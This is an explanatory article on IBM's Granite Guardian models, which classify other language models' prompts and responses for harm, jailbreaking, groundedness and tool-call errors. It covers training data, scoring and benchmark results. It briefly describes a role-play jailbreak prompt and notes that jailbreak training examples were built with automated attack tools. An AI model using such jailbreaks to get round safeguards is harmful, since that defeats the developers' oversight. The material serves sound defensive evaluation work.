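# IBM Granite Guardian: open models for detecting harmful and unsupported AI output

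## What is Granite Guardian, and what does it check for?

Granite Guardian is a family of language models from IBM Research that check the inputs and outputs of other language models. The models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines. IBM released the first of them in October 2024 and the current version, 4.1, in April 2026. A user gives the model a text and a written definition of a problem, such as harmful content. The model answers "yes" if the text fits the definition and "no" if it does not.

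Granite Guardian can check a prompt, which is what a person sends to a language model, or a response, which is what the model sends back. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), IBM's technical report on the family, gives "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as a prompt that the model would flag as harmful. *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, IBM's documentation page ("model card") for version 3.1, includes an example of a harmful response. A user asks what to hide in a friend's apartment to make it stink, and a chatbot lists ten items, including rotten eggs and a used diaper, then adds that such pranks are not a good idea. Given both the question and the answer, Granite Guardian returns "Yes", with a probability of 0.995 that the response is harmful.

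Neither case is extreme, and the first is debatable, since people get locked out of their own phones. Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that the same text can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another, and that the model does not fully account for this.

### Guardrail models

A guardrail model checks the inputs or outputs of another AI model and flags those that break a rule. The developer decides what happens to a flagged message, such as blocking it, logging it for review or asking the main model to try again.

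Most chat models have safety training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests, but this training sometimes fails, and people write prompts, known as jailbreaks, to make a model ignore its safety rules. A developer who rents a model from another company also has little say over how that company trained it. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* explains that Granite Guardian is designed to work with any language model, open or proprietary. IBM suggests using it to check a customer-facing chatbot's replies for harmful or off-policy content. IBM also recommends it as an added layer for its own Granite language models, which have built-in safety features, but warns that adversarial attacks may lead Granite Guardian itself to produce unexpected output.

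Meta had already used this approach in Llama Guard, published in 2023, and Google had used it in ShieldGemma, published a few months before IBM's 2024 release. Both are general language models trained further as safety classifiers. Llama Guard takes a conversation and a fixed list of hazard categories and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while ShieldGemma checks a text against a safety policy given in its instructions. Meta handles jailbreaks with a separate component, Prompt Guard.

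### Hallucination and retrieval

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma detect harmful content, but a business chatbot can also give an answer that is polite and safe but wrong. A language model hallucinates when it generates a claim that its sources or the facts do not support, often in the same fluent tone as the rest of its output.

One common remedy for hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and gives them to the model with the question. An airline's chatbot might fetch the baggage rules before it answers a passenger. RAG reduces hallucination, but the model can still hallucinate when the documents are irrelevant or conflict with one another. Safety training cannot ensure that a particular answer will match a particular document, so something has to compare the two when the model answers.

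Earlier models such as MiniCheck could already score the separate facts in an answer against a source text, and other detectors covered the usual safety categories. Padhi and colleagues call Granite Guardian the "first unified risk detection model family" to cover both RAG problems and those safety categories. The novelty IBM claims is the combination, which lets a developer run one model and change only the definition it receives.

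### The criteria

Granite Guardian judges a text against a criterion, which is a written definition known as a risk definition in early versions. IBM supplies a set of ready-made criteria, which fall into three groups. *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me* (k33g, 2026), a tutorial by an outside developer, labels these groups conversation safety, RAG quality and agent tool calls.

| Group | Criterion | What a "yes" means | Text judged |
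|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm (general) | The text is harmful by broad agreement | Prompt or response |
| | Social bias | It shows prejudice against a group based on shared identity or characteristics | Prompt or response |
| | Profanity | It contains swearing or crude expressions | Prompt or response |
| | Sexual content | It contains explicit sexual material | Prompt or response |
| | Violence | It promotes or describes physical harm, including self-harm and threats | Prompt or response |
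| | Unethical behaviour | It involves fraud, theft, abuse of power or similar conduct | Prompt or response |
| | Jailbreaking | It tries to get round an AI system's safeguards | Prompt |
| RAG | Context relevance | The fetched documents do not help to answer the question | Documents, against the prompt |
| | Groundedness | The response goes beyond the documents or contradicts them | Response |
| | Answer relevance | The response does not address the question | Response |
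| Tool use | Function-calling hallucination | A call to a software tool does not fit the tool's definition or the user's request | Response |

The list is based on IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks that also guides the company's wider work on safety and governance. Other organizations keep their own catalogues, such as MIT's AI Risk Repository, and some of these risks have no standard definition. Two guardrail models may therefore classify the same text differently just because their makers defined the categories differently.

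**Harm.** General harm is the default, and IBM intends it to cover the other harms in the group along with anything they miss. Some of the specific criteria have exclusions that matter when a developer uses them alone. Profanity excludes slurs against particular groups, so a developer who checks only for profanity should expect to miss some of the most offensive language. Unethical behaviour excludes physical violence and explicit bias. As an example of social bias, Padhi and colleagues give a prompt claiming that society was better when "Karethians", an invented people, stayed at home and could not vote.

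Jailbreaking differs from the rest because it concerns the intent behind a prompt. In an example from IBM's documentation, a user tells a chatbot to imagine being a bad doctor who always makes mean comments, then asks for a diagnosis of a headache. Granite Guardian returns "yes" for jailbreaking based on the prompt alone, without seeing the chatbot's reply.

Version 3.2 added two criteria to this group, described in IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*. Harm engagement means taking part in or endorsing a harmful request, and evasiveness means failing to engage without a good enough reason. This version can also judge the latest turn of a longer conversation in context, since a single message might look innocent by itself.

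The current version's criteria are less clear. IBM Research announced 4.1 as having "additional risk definitions", but the list in its model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, is shorter than the one in the documentation for 3.3. The newer list omits harm engagement, evasiveness and sexual content, although IBM lists sexual content elsewhere in the card as something the model can assess. Users can write their own definition for a missing criterion, but IBM advises testing any custom criterion.

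The **RAG** criteria test whether the search found useful documents, whether the answer stays within them, and whether the answer responds to the question. IBM's standard example for groundedness uses a short text about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. The text says that Jonas Mekas first showed the film on July 16, 1964, and that Mekas was born on December 24, 1922. The response being judged says Mekas showed the film on December 24, 1922. Every name and date in the response appears in the source, so a search for matching words would miss the error. Version 3.1 flags the response, returning "Yes" with a probability of 0.997.

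For groundedness, a "Yes" from Granite Guardian means the response is *not* grounded. The model answers "Yes" when it finds a problem, and for the three RAG criteria, the problem is that the named quality is missing. Groundedness depends on whether the fetched document supports the response, not on whether the response is true. A response can therefore be grounded even if it repeats an error in the document, or ungrounded because it includes a correct fact that the document lacks.

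A true answer can also fail on answer relevance. For example, suppose a user asks in what month the season of the AFL, a sports league, *originally* began, and a chatbot replies that it *now* begins in February. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the question.

**Tool use.** Granite Guardian checks for errors in function calls, the instructions that many language models now write, as agents, to make other software do something. A call names a tool and fills in its parameters. In IBM's example, the tool fetches comments on a video and takes the video's number under the parameter name "aweme_id". The user asks for the first 15 comments on a certain video. The model writes a call with the right video number and count, but labels the video number "video_id", a parameter that does not exist. Granite Guardian 3.1 flags the call with a probability of 0.990. The check also covers correctly formed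 calls that are wrong, such as one that fetches 20 comments when the user wanted 15. IBM added this check after version 3.0.

### Versions and what is open

The sizes below are counts of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training: 8B is eight billion and 38M is 38 million.

| Version | Date | Main models | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | October 21, 2024 | 2B, 8B | First release: harm and RAG criteria |
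| 3.1 | December 2024 | 8B | Function-calling hallucination |
| 3.2 | February 2025 | 5B; 3B mixture-of-experts | Smaller models; whole conversations; harm engagement and evasiveness |
| 3.3 | August 2025 | 8B | Optional written reasoning before the verdict |
| 4.1 | April 2026 | 8B | Better judgement of criteria that users write |
| HAP-38M | By late 2024 | 38M | Small, fast filter for hate, abuse and profanity only |

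The 5B model is the 3.1 8B model with about 30% of its parameters removed. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so it needs less computation than a standard model of the same size. HAP-38M is for applications where running a larger model on every message would be too slow or expensive.

Some of the dates are uncertain. The first comes from NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, a copy of the original model card. A copy of IBM Research's card for 3.2 gives February 26, 2024, which must be a misprint for 2025 because 3.0 did not exist yet. The month for 3.3 comes from a third-party directory, LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*.

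Guardian 4.1 appears to be the newest version. IBM has since released version 4.2 of its general-purpose language models, listed in its *Granite 4.2 Language Models* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but in late November 2026 its *Granite trust, safety and security* page still presented Guardian 4.1 as the current guardrail.

IBM publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits research and commercial use. It also publishes example code, the definitions of the criteria and the template that presents them to the model. IBM describes how it collected and generated the training data, including the age and education of the people who labelled it, but seems not to have released the finished dataset. In August 2026, a copy of Hugging Face's page for the technical report linked to no dataset. Without the data, outsiders can run, test and modify Granite Guardian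 but cannot retrain it from the same material.

### How to read the scores

Tests of guardrail models use a few standard measures. Suppose a test contains 20 harmful texts and 80 harmless ones. A guardrail model flags 15 of the harmful texts and, by mistake, 10 of the harmless ones.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful texts that the model flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
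- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls sharply if either part is low.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the accuracy on positive cases (15 of 20, or 0.75) and on negative cases (70 of 80, or 0.875), which gives about 0.81. A model that flagged nothing would be right about 80 of the 100 texts, yet its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.
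- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. The test allows 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the harmful text has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.9; guessing gives 0.5.

The first four metrics depend on the threshold, the probability above which a text is flagged, but AUC does not. A model can therefore rank texts well and still have a poor F1 at the threshold a developer chooses.

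Precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful texts are in the test set. If the example had 720 more harmless texts and the model made mistakes at the same rate, it would raise 100 false alarms in total, alongside its 15 correct flags. Recall and balanced accuracy would stay the same, but precision would drop to 0.13 and F1 to 0.22. Most messages to an ordinary business chatbot are harmless, so a model with a good F1 on a test set full of harmful texts can still raise a great many false alarms in daily use.

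## How was it trained, and how does it reach a verdict?

IBM turned a general chat model into the Granite Guardian classifier by training it further on thousands of texts, each paired with a criterion and the correct answer, "Yes" or "No". Padhi and colleagues describe this process for version 3.0. IBM has published less about how it trained later versions, although IBM Research gives the same account of the human-labelled data for 4.1.

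### Human labels

DataForce, a data annotation company, supplied the human labels in three batches. For the first, IBM took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic built to train a harmless chatbot. IBM kept only the opening message of each conversation and generated new replies with two of its own Granite models and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. This produced 7,000 prompt-response pairs.

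Three people independently labelled the prompt and the response in each pair as safe or unsafe and chose a category for each. Six of the categories match Granite Guardian's specific harm criteria. The other two are "AI refusal", for a chatbot that declines a request, and "other". The guidelines also allowed the labellers to use common sense, so they could mark a prompt as unsafe even if it fit none of the six harm categories.

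The three people did not always agree. In a shorter version of the report for a 2025 conference, Padhi and colleagues describe two ways of combining the labels. Under the strict method, a prompt counts as unsafe if at least two people marked it unsafe. Under the relaxed method, one is enough. A model trained only on relaxed labels would learn to flag anything that one person in three objects to. IBM used both methods but does not give their proportions in the final training set.

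The second batch concentrated on hard cases. IBM trained an early Granite Guardian on the first batch and ran it on about 11,000 unlabelled HH-RLHF examples. IBM then picked 1,000 for which the model gave "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities, since human labels are more useful there than on texts the model already classifies confidently. To keep some balance, IBM took 400 responses that the model had flagged and 600 that it had not. The model had flagged only 409 in total, so some of the 400 were probably not close cases.

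The third batch was about 2,000 pairs of synthetic text, which brings the total to roughly 10,000 pairs.

IBM's table of annotators lists 18 people, all in the United States and eight in Florida. Eleven are women, 15 have at least a bachelor's degree, and the 13 who gave their age were between 24 and 55. IBM calls the group "socioeconomically diverse", but the table doesn't include incomes or occupations, and the annotators are much better educated than Americans in general. Views on what counts as profanity or prejudice differ between countries, and these labels come from people in only one. IBM also trained and tested the model only on English.

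Padhi and colleagues also report how well the annotators agreed with one another:

| Category | Agreement on prompts | Agreement on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical behaviour | 0.894 | 0.883 |
| Sexual content | 0.890 | 0.822 |
| Bias | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Violence | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Profanity | 0.817 | 0.842 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.725 | 0.670 |
| AI refusal | – | 0.689 |
| Other | 0.892 | 0.811 |

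Padhi and colleagues do not name the agreement statistic, so 0.670 does not necessarily mean that people agreed 67% of the time. Still, jailbreaking clearly has the least agreement of any category, probably because it depends on intent. One of the report's examples of a jailbreaking prompt is a question, posed "out of curiosity", about the rules people commonly use for their passwords, which someone choosing a password might also ask. Annotators may also have chosen category labels less carefully than safe-or-unsafe labels, since Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that there was limited incentive to work through the subcategories thoroughly.

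### Synthetic data

IBM used language models to write further training examples, some of them harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" Without these, a classifier can learn to flag violent words regardless of what the sentence means. IBM asked two Mixtral models for prompts like this in ten categories, including figurative language, historical events and words with two meanings. The categories come from XSTest, a published test of whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. IBM also evaluates Granite Guardian on responses to XSTest prompts, so this part of the training data resembles one of the tests.

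For harmful prompts, IBM adapted an existing three-level taxonomy. Its four top-level categories are privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses, which divide into 13 subcategories and then into specific topics. Medical advice, for example, is a topic under material harm, a subcategory of misinformation. For each topic, the Mixtral models wrote requests that a chatbot should refuse. Granite Guardian has no ready-made criterion for misinformation or privacy, so those examples probably helped to train the general harm criterion.

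The data also includes jailbreaks. IBM made some by having a model rewrite plainly harmful prompts, and others with automated tools for attacking language models.

The three models that had answered the HH-RLHF prompts then answered the new harmful and harmless ones. They received each harmless prompt in three versions: alone, with a note asking them to comply, and with a note asking them to refuse. This gave IBM needless refusals as well as helpful answers. The third DataForce batch came from these pairs of prompts and responses.

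The RAG criteria needed training examples with documents, so IBM started from HotPotQA and SQuAD 2.0, two public datasets of questions with passages and correct answers, and had a language model write faulty versions. Padhi and colleagues include a worked example in the model's instructions. One paragraph describes Peggy Seeger, an American folk singer who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to the singer Ewan MacColl. A second explains that MacColl was the stage name of James Henry Miller. The question is what nationality Miller's wife was, and the correct answer is American.

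From this the model writes out the correct answer in full and adds three faulty items, paraphrased here:

| Faulty item | What is wrong | Criterion it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's wife has lived in Britain for more than 30 years. | True, but it does not give her nationality | Answer relevance |
| Miller's wife was British. | The passage calls her American | Groundedness |
| What is the name of Peggy Seeger's father? | The passage does not mention him | Context relevance |

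Granite Guardian should answer "Yes" for all three and "No" for the original question and correct answer. The faulty items are close to the right ones. A hurried reader could make the "British" mistake because the passage mentions Britain, and the question about Seeger's father is at least about the right person. Such subtle faults should teach the model more than random wrong answers would.

This method can mislabel examples because the label depends on what IBM asked the generating model to write, and Padhi and colleagues describe human checks only for the safety data. If the model was asked for a wrong answer but accidentally wrote a correct one, the training set may contain that correct answer labelled as ungrounded. For groundedness, IBM also used MNLI and SNLI, two older datasets of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

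### The template

IBM put every example into the same written form, or template, which has four parts:

1. **Role.** The model is a "safety agent", and its task is to judge either the user's message or the assistant's.
2. **Text.** The messages or documents appear between markers that show where they begin and end.
3. **Criterion.** The written definition appears between markers of its own.
4. **Question.** The template asks whether the message is harmful according to the definition, and requires "Yes" or "No".

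The second part changes with the criterion. To judge whether a response is harmful, the model receives the response and the user's prompt. For groundedness, it receives the response and the documents but not the user's question, so it cannot detect that a response misses the question. For answer relevance, it receives the response and the question but not the documents, so it cannot use them to detect false claims. A developer who wants to catch both problems has to run the model twice.

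IBM warns against using any other format, which could lead to unexpected or even harmful output.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Padhi and colleagues fine-tuned the 2B and 8B versions of Granite 3.0 Instruct. They presented the completed template as a user's message and the label as the assistant's reply, so the task had the same form as an ordinary chat. Training then adjusted each model's parameters to make the correct reply more probable.

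IBM trained the model with a learning rate of one millionth, which kept each adjustment small, and ran through the data up to seven times. IBM then kept the version with the lowest cross-entropy loss on a separate validation set, meaning the one that gave the correct labels the highest probability overall. The risk categories had similar amounts of data, so Padhi and colleagues weighted them equally.

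They also tried starting from the base model, which has been trained to continue text but not, like the instruct model, to follow requests. The instruct model worked better. They hypothesize that safety training had already trained it to distinguish desirable outcomes from undesirable ones. This is plausible, but they publish no figures for the comparison and do not test the explanation. The instruct model has also been trained to answer questions in a chat, which could account for some of the difference.

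### From tokens to a probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the early versions, Granite Guardian's first token is the verdict. The probability of a "yes" may be split between several spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", so Padhi and colleagues add the spellings together:

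- **Y** is the sum of the probabilities of all "yes" variants among the 20 most likely tokens.
- **N** is the same sum for all "no" variants.
- **Probability of risk** = Y / (Y + N).

The report's formula for the last step applies a softmax, a standard function for turning scores into probabilities, to the logarithms of Y and N, which gives the same result.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.02. The remaining 0.03 belongs to unrelated tokens and is ignored.

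- Y = 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65
- N = 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32
- Probability of risk = 0.65 / 0.97 = 0.67

Using only the capitalised words would give 0.55 / 0.85, or 0.65, so adding the variants makes little difference here. Padhi and colleagues call their formula an improvement on that simpler method but do not report a comparison.

The report and the published code also differ slightly in which tokens they count. Under the report's description, any token that contains "yes" or "no" counts, which would include "not" and "know". IBM's code for version 3.1 counts only tokens that match one of the two words exactly, ignoring spaces and capitalization.

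### Thresholds

A developer sets a threshold to turn the probability into a decision. The invented text above, with a probability of 0.67, counts as harmful at the standard threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.8. A homework helper for children might use 0.3, accepting more false alarms, while a writing tool for crime novelists might use 0.9 and miss more harmful text.

The word the model prints can occasionally differ from the verdict given by the 0.5 threshold. Suppose "No" has a probability of 0.45, "Yes" 0.30 and "yes" 0.20. The model prints "No" because it is the most likely token, but the formula gives 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which counts as "Yes". Developers should therefore decide in advance whether to use the word or the number.

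In *What is Granite Guardian?*, an explainer on IBM's website, Harkar suggests three bands: 0 to 0.3 is safe, 0.4 to 0.7 needs review, and 0.8 to 1.0 calls for flagging or restricting the text. These are reasonable starting points, although there are gaps between them. Harkar also describes the score as a measure of severity, which is misleading because the formula measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". The list of smelly things to hide in a friend's apartment scored 0.995, although a chatbot could write much more harmful text.

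Version 3.2 added a confidence level, expressed in words, to the model's output. IBM (2025) calls this "verbalized confidence" and presents it as a way to acknowledge ambiguity. In IBM's example code, the output is "Yes" with the confidence "High". A word is easier to read than a probability, but a developer cannot use it to set a fine threshold.

### Thinking mode

Version 3.3 added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. With thinking mode off, it gives only the verdict. In both modes, the "yes" or "no" now appears between score tags, a pair of markers that let software find the verdict in a longer output.

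IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.3 8B* (2025) includes the model's reasoning for the Andy Warhol example. The model copies the relevant sentences from the document, identifies the date in the response as Mekas's date of birth, not the date of the screening, and marks it as the error. A developer can check each step against the document and see which words to correct.

In another, less impressive example, a user's message contains a social security number, and the model has to decide whether the message includes personal information. Its output runs to six paragraphs before concluding that it does, and includes a suggestion to "brainstorm new ideas". Generating this much text takes time. IBM's example code for version 3.3 allows up to 2,048 tokens of output, compared with 20 for version 3.1. IBM Research recommends thinking mode for users who want a justification they can read, and non-thinking mode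 for those who need a fast answer.

IBM Research also warns that the reasoning "may not be faithful", meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. The documentation for 3.3 adds that the reasoning may be misleading, inaccurate or incomplete, and tells users to check it before relying on it. A reader can confirm the error in the Warhol example from the document alone, but there is usually no such document for a verdict on social bias, so the explanation is harder to check.

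The new format also makes the probability harder to use. The verdict is no longer the first token, and IBM Research's example code for 4.1 reads only the word between the score tags, so a developer who wants a threshold has to extract the token probabilities separately. In thinking mode, these probabilities may not help much, because the model has usually written its conclusion before the score, which probably pushes them close to 0 or 1.

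### Custom criteria

The criterion is ordinary text in the model's input, so users can replace it with their own rule. Version 3.0 allowed this, but its template framed the question as whether a message was "harmful", which doesn't suit a criterion such as the length of a poem. Version 3.3 has a separate setting for custom criteria, yet in IBM's examples the reasoning still ends with a statement that there is "a risk associated". The 4.1 template has neutral instructions to return "yes" if the assistant's last message meets the criterion and "no" if it does not.

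IBM Research demonstrates this with a request for a poem about the ocean, in exactly four lines that each start with a capital letter. The poem has four lines, but the last begins with a small "a". The criterion is that each line of the response starts with a capital letter, and the model returns "no". The instructions also allow some flexibility. In the social security example, the text to judge comes from the user, and there is no assistant message. The criterion makes this clear by referring to the "user message", and the model correctly returns "yes".

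With custom criteria, a "yes" means only that the text meets the criterion, which is bad if the criterion is "contains violence" and good if it is "has four lines". Mozilla.ai's documentation page *GraniteGuardian* explains that its guardrail library treats every "yes" as a violation, so users have to word their criteria as violations. If they used the capital-letter rule as IBM Research wrote it, the library would reject correct poems and accept the faulty one. They would need to write something like "at least one line starts with a small letter" instead.

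Labels in other software can add to the confusion. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page for people who run the model on their own computers, also uses a capital-letter rule for poems as its example of a custom criterion. The example appears under the heading "Custom Harm", although a "yes" here means that nothing is wrong.

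## What do IBM's own tests show?

In IBM's own tests, Granite Guardian was among the best open harm detectors when it came out in 2024, and it has improved only a little at that task since. Its larger gains have been in checking tool calls and judging custom criteria.

### Harmful content in 2024

Padhi and colleagues compared version 3.0 with four Llama Guard models and three ShieldGemma models on public collections of prompts and responses. They pooled the texts and counted a text as harmful if its original collection had marked it unsafe for any reason. About 40% of the texts were harmful by this definition. The table shows five of the nine models.

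| Model | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.627 | 0.852 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.295 | 0.849 |

The 8B model had the highest AUC and F1 of the nine models. It caught more of the harmful texts than Llama Guard 2 (74% against 63%), but more of its flags were mistakes (22% against 15%). The 2B model is harder to recommend because nearly four in ten of its flags were wrong and its AUC was lower than that of every Llama Guard model, including one with only a billion parameters.

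The comparison with ShieldGemma is unfair. Padhi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma a single policy, "Dangerous Content", for every test, while Granite Guardian had its general definition of harm and Llama Guard had its full list of hazards. A racist or sexually explicit text doesn't necessarily break a rule about dangerous content. A test set from OpenAI includes many such texts, and no ShieldGemma model reached an F1 of 0.25 on it. ShieldGemma's low recall is probably due largely to the policy it was given.

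Granite Guardian's lead over Llama Guard varies by test set. The next table gives the AUC of Granite Guardian 3.0 8B on each set, beside the best result from any of the four Llama Guard models.

| Test set | Texts (harmful) | Contents | Granite Guardian | Best Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 359 (233) | Prompts from HH-RLHF | 0.924 | 0.852 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 (1,733) | Replies to prompts partly from HH-RLHF | 0.895 | 0.831 |
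| SafeRLHF | 2,000 (1,000) | Safe and unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts | 0.846 | 0.822 |
| ToxicChat | 2,853 (362) | Real messages to a chatbot demo in 2023 | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 (522) | Prompts labelled for hate, violence, sexual content and similar | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| XSTest responses | 446 (78) | Replies to XSTest prompts | 0.979 | 0.994 |

Granite Guardian leads on the sets that draw on HH-RLHF and narrowly trails on the others. IBM also took the prompts for its human-labelled training data from HH-RLHF, and the HH-RLHF sets make up about half of the pooled texts. Training on similar prompts may therefore have helped Granite Guardian. This is an inference, since Padhi and colleagues do not report whether any prompt appears in both the training data and the tests. They describe the benchmarks as favouring "out-of-distribution" data (data unlike the training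 set), which is hard to accept for the three HH-RLHF sets. The rival models may have had similar help, because the comparison did not account for overlap with their training data either. The comparison is also demanding for Granite Guardian because it is compared with a different Llama Guard model on almost every row.

Two smaller sets, HarmBench (239 prompts) and SimpleSafetyTests (100), contain only harmful prompts, so they can measure recall but not false alarms. With the jailbreaking criterion, Granite Guardian caught every jailbreak in ToxicChat, a recall of 1.0. A model that always answered "yes" would have the same recall, and Padhi and colleagues do not report how many ordinary messages Granite Guardian flagged.

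IBM also uses a version of XSTest that tests something closer to refusal than harm. It counts any reply that complies with the request as harmful, which makes 271 of 449 replies "harmful", compared with 78 of 446 in the ordinary version. Granite Guardian 3.0 8B has an F1 of only 0.401 on this version, and no other model does much better. A model that correctly passes helpful answers to harmless questions can be expected to score low on this test.

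### False alarms in daily use

ToxicChat is the closest of these sets to ordinary traffic, but 13% of its messages are harmful. Most business chatbots probably receive a far smaller share. Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that AUC can mislead when an application cannot tolerate many false alarms, so they also measured how much harmful text each model catches when it may flag only a fixed share of harmless text. When that share is 10%, the 8B model catches 68% of harmful texts.

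Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. The other 9,900 are harmless. IBM's figures would then give these results:

| Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | Caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.6% | 68 | 990 |
| 1% | 29.0% | 29 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 7 | 10 |

At the first setting, only about one flag in 16 is correct. A company that blocked every flagged message would turn away 990 innocent users to stop 68 harmful prompts, and 32 more would still get through. At the strictest setting there are almost no false alarms, but the filter misses 93% of the harmful texts. Padhi and colleagues call the results at low false positive rates "strong performance", which is generous given that miss rate. The other models have the same difficulty, though at the 1% setting Llama Guard 3 8B does slightly better than Granite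 Guardian, catching 32% of the harmful texts.

Real traffic could be easier to classify than the benchmarks, because many of their harmless texts come from collections built around harmful requests, or from XSTest, whose harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones. A question about a delivery date is less likely to trigger a false alarm. A developer can measure the false alarm rate by running the model on a few thousand of their own harmless messages, then choose the threshold from the results.

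### Groundedness in 2024

Padhi and colleagues tested groundedness on nine datasets from TRUE, a benchmark of texts that people have judged to be consistent or inconsistent with a source. Five contain machine-written summaries of news articles. Three contain dialogue, including DialFact, which pairs claims made in conversation with evidence from Wikipedia. The ninth, PAWS, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

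| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.873 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.854 |
| WeCheck 0.4B | 0.850 |
| ANLI-T5 11B | 0.815 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.800 |

Second place is a good result for Granite Guardian 8B, since it also checks for profanity and jailbreaks, while the other three models detect only unsupported claims. But WeCheck came within 0.004 of its score with about a twentieth of the parameters. Granite Guardian 8B had the best score on three of the nine datasets, including DialFact at 0.946. It was weakest on MNBM, a set of news summaries, where it scored 0.719 and WeCheck scored 0.830.

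The average gives every dataset equal weight, so the 235 summaries in one dataset count as much as DialFact's 8,689 claims. None of the nine datasets tests a complete RAG system that searches for documents and then answers a question.

A good AUC on groundedness does not guarantee accurate yes-or-no verdicts. IBM later published the balanced accuracy of newer versions on the same datasets. Version 3.1 averaged 0.725 and scored only 0.630 on DialFact, where version 3.0 had an AUC of 0.946. The comparison is loose because these are different models. A likely reason for the gap is that the model ranks claims well but the standard threshold between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place. A developer who sees weak results on groundedness should therefore try moving the threshold before giving up on the model.

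### From 3.1 to 4.1

The model card for 4.1 compares the newer versions with one another, using F1 for harm and balanced accuracy for everything else. "Thinking" marks the runs in thinking mode.

| Test | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 thinking | 4.1 | 4.1 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, pooled test sets | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Groundedness, LLM-AggreFact | 0.709 | 0.761 | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
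| Tool calls, FC Reward Bench | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Custom criteria, IFEval | – | 0.458 | 0.404 | 0.844 | 0.827 |
| Custom criteria, InfoBench (human labels) | – | 0.535 | 0.366 | 0.706 | 0.688 |
| Custom criteria, InfoBench (GPT-4 labels) | – | 0.585 | 0.358 | 0.726 | 0.705 |

**Harm** detection scores have stayed near 0.8 since version 3.1. IBM Research fairly describes 4.1 as having "maintained" safety, although some individual scores changed. With thinking turned off, F1 on BeaverTails fell from 0.84 in version 3.3 to 0.79 in 4.1, while F1 on the OpenAI set rose from 0.77 to 0.83. These figures give a developer who only wants to detect harm little reason to upgrade from 3.3.

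The same card states that the model outperforms other open-source models in its field on standard benchmarks. The card's tables for harm, groundedness and tool calls include only Granite Guardian models, so they cannot support that claim.

Average **groundedness** scores on LLM-AggreFact improved between versions 3.1 and 3.3, but not after that. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes LLM-AggreFact as 11 datasets of claims paired with documents, labelled by experts according to whether the documents support the claim. Scores vary widely between datasets. Version 4.1 without thinking scores 0.834 on RAGTruth, but 0.603 on ExpertQA, not far above guessing. The ExpertQA score has stayed at about 0.60 in every version since 3.1. On AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the score fell from 0.669 in version 3.3 to 0.598 in version 4.1 without thinking.

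Removing parameters to make the smaller version 3.2 left the harm score almost the same as 3.1's, at 0.78, but lowered the groundedness score from 0.709 to 0.665. Comparing an answer with a document seems to need more parameters than recognising a threat or a swear word.

**Tool-call checking** has improved with each 8B version, from 0.64 to 0.74 to 0.79, but the latest version still makes many errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 50 of them wrong, and the model is 79% accurate on both correct and wrong calls. It would catch about 40 of the wrong calls and flag about 200 of the correct ones. Most flags would be false alarms, so it may be better for the agent to recheck a flagged call than to stop.

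### Custom criteria

The largest improvement is on IFEval, where the score rose from 0.458 to 0.844. Each prompt in this test contains several requirements that a program can check, such as wrapping the whole response in double quotation marks or ending it with the word "complaint". Granite Guardian has to judge whether another model's response meets them.

Version 3.3 did worse than guessing, which usually means a model is making a systematic mistake. It had learned to answer "yes" when it found a problem, so it may have answered "no" to responses that did exactly what the user asked. IBM Research doesn't explain the result, but this mistake would also fit the scores of about 0.36 on InfoBench in thinking mode.

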